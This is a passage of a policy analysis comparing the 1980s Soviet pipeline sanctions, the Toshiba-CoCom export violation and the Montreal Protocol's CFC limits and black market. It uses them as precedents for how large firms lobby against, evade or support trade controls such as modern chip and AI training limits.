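Nvidia is only one case, and its success in getting the chip controls loosened may owe as much to Jensen Huang's access to President Trump, or to the trade talks with China, as to the concentration of gains in a few firms. Three older controls also fell on a few large firms: the American sanctions of 1981–82 on equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, the Western controls that a Toshiba subsidiary broke in 1983, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that deplete the ozone layer.

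Three chosen cases can disprove a general rule, such as that large firms always get a control relaxed, and can reveal causes that are hard to see in the chip case. They can't show how often each outcome occurs. These cases are famous partly because something dramatic happened, and a control that officials eroded by quietly granting licences would have attracted less attention. The pipeline and Toshiba cases also share a decade, a target and an American president, so they aren't fully independent tests.

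| | Pipeline sanctions | Toshiba and CoCom | CFC limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden trade that got through | European turbines and compressors, shipped openly | Eight milling machines, shipped secretly | In the mid-1990s, perhaps 12% of world production |
| Formal relaxation | Complete, after ten and a half months | Congress narrowed the penalty before it became law | None for the main limits, which governments tightened |
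| Enforcement effort | Washington softened its penalties within weeks | Weak punishment, but stricter rules afterwards | Slow at first, then strong in the United States |
| Restoration | Never | Tougher penalties for later offenders within about a year | Smuggling into the United States fell within a few years, but some of it moved to Europe |

### The Soviet gas pipeline

Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, and President Reagan responded by banning sales of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban took effect on 30 December, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). It stopped General Electric (GE) from exporting rotors for the compressors that would push gas through a new pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. Multinational Monitor (1982) put GE's blocked contract at $175 million, less than 1% of the company's yearly sales.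 Caterpillar was due to supply 200 pipelaying machines. Its spokesman complained that customers would "simply buy from Komatsu", a Japanese rival that was already discussing a contract for 150 machines.

European companies held most of the pipeline contracts, and the French company Alsthom could make GE's rotors under licence. In June 1982 Reagan therefore extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to foreign firms using American designs. Europe had much more to lose. The Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline* (1982) valued the German firm AEG-Kanis's contract at $265 million and warned that losing it might bankrupt the firm's parent company. The Heritage Foundation's *Is the Soviet Gas Pipeline a Steel Noose?* estimated that European firms would sell the Soviets about $15 billion of equipment and technology in all.

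Four European governments told their firms to ignore the wider ban. In August a freighter left Le Havre with three compressors for the pipeline, according to *Ship sails for Soviet port, defying U.S*, a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. Washington immediately cut off American exports to the two manufacturers, Dresser France and Creusot-Loire. Britain then ordered the engineering firm John Brown to ship the first six of 21 turbines, and American officials considered a lighter penalty. One said a full ban on buying American goods "could destroy the firm, and the British are good allies", according to another report in Papers Past.

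These large firms evaded the ban openly, although theory predicts that large gainers will mostly lobby instead. They could because their own governments had ordered them to, and because Washington didn't want to ruin an ally's company. Anyone could watch the ships leave, so detection was certain, but within weeks the threat of punishment was no longer credible.

An earlier embargo also suggests that whether firms complied depended more on their governments than on their size. In 1962 the United States persuaded its NATO allies to oppose sales of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline, according to a newspaper article that the Congressional Research Service reprinted. West Germany stopped three big steel companies from fulfilling $28 million of contracts. Britain regarded the NATO resolution as non-binding and kept selling, and Italy honoured its existing contracts. The Soviet Union made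 no pipe of that size in 1961 but was making 600,000 tons a year by 1965.

American firms behaved more as the theory predicts. Caterpillar had its headquarters in Peoria, Illinois, in the home district of Bob Michel, the House Republican leader. According to Illinois Periodicals Online, Senator Charles Percy of Illinois took Michel and other members of Congress to see administration officials in June and complained that the sanctions had sent thousands of the state's jobs abroad. The US Chamber of Commerce also objected, mainly because the new rules applied to existing contracts and foreign companies.

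On 29 September the House voted 209 to 197 to pass a bill ending the controls. Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 707* shows that members had first voted 206 to 203 to make this conditional on the president certifying that the Soviets weren't using forced labour on the pipeline, so Reagan could have kept the sanctions by withholding the certification. Three weeks later he told a rally in Peoria that the sanctions had hurt Caterpillar and that he was open to alternatives, according to a transcript from the Reagan Library (1982).

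Reagan lifted both bans on 13 November, according to the page for his *Diary Entry* (1982). The wider ban had lasted less than five months. Allied resistance explains the timing better than an attempt to save Republican seats in Illinois, since for that he would presumably have acted before the midterm elections on 2 November. Four days before the announcement, the National Security Council (1982) met to discuss the sanctions together with an allied agreement on East-West trade. Reagan said he was lifting the sanctions because the allies had agreed to a plan, but French officials denied that there was any agreement, according to Papers Past. If they were right, Washington got very little in return for lifting the sanctions.

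This control eroded faster than either the oil sanctions or the chip controls. Only one office had to approve the repeal, as with the main chip rule, but the ban depended on the cooperation of governments that had never agreed to it. Concentrated gains probably added to the pressure. Drezner's finding that governments undermine sanctions more than private firms do fits this case at least as well.

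### Toshiba and its American customers

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was an informal group of the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. From 1949 to 1994 its members agreed on lists of technology to withhold from the Soviet bloc. In 1983 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, broke the rules by selling the Soviets milling machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, took part in the sale, which involved eight machines according to the Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle*.

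The American senator John Heinz estimated that the violators gained about $40 million. The whole Toshiba group sold $2.6 billion of goods in the United States in 1986. If it kept 5% of that as profit, losing the American market for two years would cost it about $260 million. The group should therefore have expected to lose money on the sale if the chance of such a ban was more than about 15%. But the subsidiary made the sale, and an investigation that Toshiba paid for found that the parent company wasn't involved. A large firm may have too much to lose to evade a control, while one of its divisions, with its own sales targets, behaves more like a small trader.

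According to the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*, the agency briefed officials in August 1987 on strong but inconclusive evidence that the parent company, Toshiba, had itself been involved in transfers of microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Toshiba Computer Technology Sales Are Cited in New Charges* that when a congressman made a similar charge, Pentagon officials and Toshiba both called it untrue.

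In late June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban all Toshiba imports for two to five years. Toshiba paid one law firm $4.3 million over a year, and Heinz estimated that the whole campaign would cost more than $9 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Corp. Paid Lobbyists Millions to Soften Sanctions*. On the same assumption about profit, a $9 million campaign would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of even a two-year ban by 3.5 percentage points. Toshiba's lead lawyer said most of the fees went on the investigation and on a strict compliance plan, which helped persuade the Reagan administration to oppose the ban.

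Hundreds of American companies also pleaded for leniency because they used Toshiba parts. Apple bought its laser printers from a Toshiba subsidiary, and the printer maker Dataproducts said it wouldn't have a laser printer without Toshiba's engine. In Olson's view, a group this large and varied would normally struggle to organise, and some companies did stay quiet so that competitors wouldn't learn how dependent they were. But IBM and AT&T had enough at stake to lobby on their own, and Toshiba was paying for a campaign that would benefit them all. American distributors of Toshiba products told senators that a ban would eliminate 100,000 jobs. One firm with a large stake can therefore get many firms with smaller stakes to speak up for it.

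The campaign didn't have to win over the executive branch, because officials at the White House and the State, Defense and Commerce departments thought the ban would make it harder to persuade Japan to enforce its own controls. Japan's trade minister, Hajime Tamura, had flown to Washington in July 1987, called the sale an "unforgivable criminal act" and promised bold measures, as the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Sale ‘Criminal,’ Japanese Says* (1987) reported. Toshiba's lobbying, like Nvidia's, seems to have worked best where officials already had reasons to agree.

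Congressional negotiators settled on a much smaller penalty in April 1988, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. They banned all imports from Toshiba Machine for three years, but for the parent company they only stopped government purchases, which were worth about $100 million a year, or 4% of Toshiba's American sales. Exemptions in the law would probably let Toshiba keep most of those sales. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Still Exports to U.S. Despite Ban* (1988) found that Toshiba Machine was still shipping to the United States four months after Reagan signed the law, because the White House hadn't published the regulations, and Heinz concluded that "up to a point crime does pay".

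Toshiba's lobbying saved the company from most of the punishment, but governments still tightened the export controls. The same law created standing penalties for serious CoCom violations after August 1988 (text on CustomsMobile). A National Academy of Sciences report had encouraged people who wanted looser controls, but Multinational Monitor (1987) reported that the Toshiba disclosure had "taken the wind out of their sails". A scandal involving one prominent firm had a similar effect on chip policy in November 2026.

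### Did longer lists make CoCom members defect?

*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that CoCom weakened as its lists of banned goods grew. The lists grew because civilian technology helped the Soviet military, because Washington used export controls to punish Soviet behaviour, and because American politicians wanted to look tough. With a longer list, officials have more licences to review. Allies also lose more trade for less obvious gains in security, so they have less reason to enforce the controls.

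CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when it concentrated on goods with clear military uses, but in the 1970s members asked for thousands of exceptions a year. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests and reconsidered only after learning that French firms were selling similar machines. France partly justified its sale by saying that CoCom "did not work very well". One member's defection thus encouraged another's, much as each new evader makes evasion safer for the rest.

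The timing fits the argument less well. The surge in exceptions came during the détente of the 1970s, when the US government was asking for more of them, while much of the widening that the article describes came in the late 1970s and 1980s. Détente alone could explain the exceptions. The Toshiba sale also doesn't show that companies broke the rules because the rules covered too much, since machines for making quiet submarine propellers would belong on even a very short list.

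The pipeline sanctions are better evidence for the argument. The United States restricted energy equipment that CoCom let its members sell, and its allies openly defied the restrictions. As a control spreads from a few critical products to ordinary trade, its costs fall on more firms and countries. Gains from defection that were concentrated in a few firms can then spread across many, and more governments have a reason to object.

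### Why DuPont came to support limits on CFCs

Manufacturers used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams, and to clean electronics. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. When two chemists proposed in 1974 that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, DuPont campaigned against regulation and warned of the cost to the economy, but in 1986 it supported international limits.

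Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, attribute much of this change to profit. Consumer pressure and a ban had ended most use of CFCs in aerosols in the United States in the 1970s. That left producers with too many factories, and prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont had identified possible substitutes, but they were more expensive to make, and customers wouldn't buy them while cheap CFCs were on sale. In the *DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues* (1986), the company complained that neither the market nor regulation gave it enough reason to start selling the substitutes.

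An international limit would provide that reason. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, with fewer competitors able to make them. Even if the price rose only fivefold and half the customers left, revenue would be two and a half times as high. Refrigerator makers had little reason to fight the limit, because the chemical was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. The control itself therefore concentrated gains among the producers and spread costs across the users, so Wilson's client politics, which usually helps firms weaken a rule, helped to strengthen one.

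DuPont also needed the limit to apply to its rivals. US producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the American aerosol ban, while European companies kept selling. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont's support for the treaty depended on assurances that European producers wouldn't gain an advantage from it.

In March 1988, within days of a NASA panel's report of unexpectedly large ozone losses, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether, and it gave the science as its reason. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, accepts that the evidence mattered but points out that the report didn't require any particular policy. DuPont could have insisted, as most CFC users did, that the existing limits were enough. Its decision made it easier for governments to adopt a complete phase-out.

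Other large producers had different reasons. Hoechst, the biggest in Germany, endorsed a phase-out in December 1988. CFCs brought in only 0.5% of its revenue by the late 1980s, and Falkner thinks its managers didn't want more bad publicity for so small a business. A large firm may therefore accept a control because it expects to gain or because it has little to lose.

DuPont's support had limits too. The company wanted 20 or 30 years for the transition, while the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted ten. DuPont also planned to meet as much as 40% of future demand with HCFCs, substitutes that still damage the ozone layer, though less. It opposed limits on HCFCs, but Congress restricted them in 1990. Some AI firms also support restraint, but a training limit wouldn't give them an obvious replacement product to sell at a higher price.

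### The black market in CFCs

The Montreal Protocol originally required a 50% cut in CFC production. Governments later agreed to a complete phase-out, which took effect in the European Union in 1995 and the United States in 1996, with a few exceptions. Developing countries had about another decade. Millions of existing refrigerators and car air conditioners still needed CFCs, so a trader could buy the chemicals cheaply where production was legal and sell them where it wasn't. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *Crime and Crime Again* (2023) reports that one common CFC cost $2 a kilogram in China and $35 in the EU.

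Many smuggled shipments depended on false descriptions. Some traders declared that a cargo was passing through Miami on its way to Latin America, then sold it in the United States. Others labelled new CFCs as recycled, because the treaty didn't restrict trade in recycled material, and one Chinese supplier offered fake recycling certificates. Smugglers on the border between Nepal and India moved cylinders by handcart.

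Estimates of this trade vary widely. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Customs block trade in over 1,300 tonnes of illegal refrigerant* puts it at 20,000 tons a year in the 1990s, worth $150 million to $300 million, or over 12% of world CFC production. An industry history, EFCTC's *A Brief History of Illegal Trade in ODSs and HFCs*, gives up to 38,000 tons for the mid-1990s, or 20% of legal trade. Both suggest a far smaller share than the shadow fleet has of Russian oil exports.

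Theory predicts roughly this kind of evasion when gains are diffuse, though a few traders were quite large. One Florida shipping company brought in more than 3,000 tonnes. American authorities estimated that smugglers imported 7,500 to 15,000 tonnes of the most common CFC in 1994 and 1995, so this company may have handled a fifth to two-fifths of it. As with smuggled chips, investigators were most likely to find the big networks.

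The penalties differed sharply between countries. The manager of the Florida company received five years in prison. The director of Taifun, a German company that imported 650 tonnes of CFCs from China, received a suspended sentence and a fine equivalent to €230,000. At the prices above, those CFCs could have brought in about $21 million more than they cost, so a fine of that size wouldn't deter a trader even if detection were certain.

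An American task force set up in 1995 against CFC smuggling combined customs officers, the FBI and environmental officials. Between 1998 and mid-2003, its cases produced 119 convictions or guilty pleas and $40 million in fines. The Independent's *Russian mafia to dump outlawed CFCs on UK* reported that the American black market had virtually closed, but warned that the smugglers were turning to Britain. The newspaper found that the European Commission had authorised 500 tonnes of Russian CFCs for import into Britain in one year, but trade statistics showed 3,800 tonnes arriving in the first six months.

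Makers of the substitutes had alerted British officials to that gap. DuPont and ICI, the largest British producer, had each invested about $500 million in substitutes, according to Down To Earth's *The ozone piracy*, and cheap contraband was cutting into their sales. ACHR News' *CFCs Go to Washington* describes how a US industry alliance that included CFC producers joined a government campaign against illegal imports. The large firms knew the prices and trade routes, so they could spot suspicious sales sooner than customs officers could. Because they gained from enforcement, they had reason to pay for some of it.

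The producers' help was partly self-interested. The Roanoke Times reported that Western governments had tried to give Western manufacturers, including DuPont, the exclusive right to export one CFC to developing countries. Still, the producers' investments made the control harder to repeal, because the largest producers would have lost money if customers had gone back to cheap CFCs. In 1995, two Republican members of Congress introduced bills to postpone or cancel the American ban, but neither bill became law.

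Evasion returned long after the rules were in place. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency reported in *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China* that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had confirmed using a banned CFC to make insulating foam. Executives told investigators that the practice was common across the industry. In 2025 a customs operation involving 120 administrations seized 168 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals and the newer refrigerants that replaced them, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Illegal HFC trade*.
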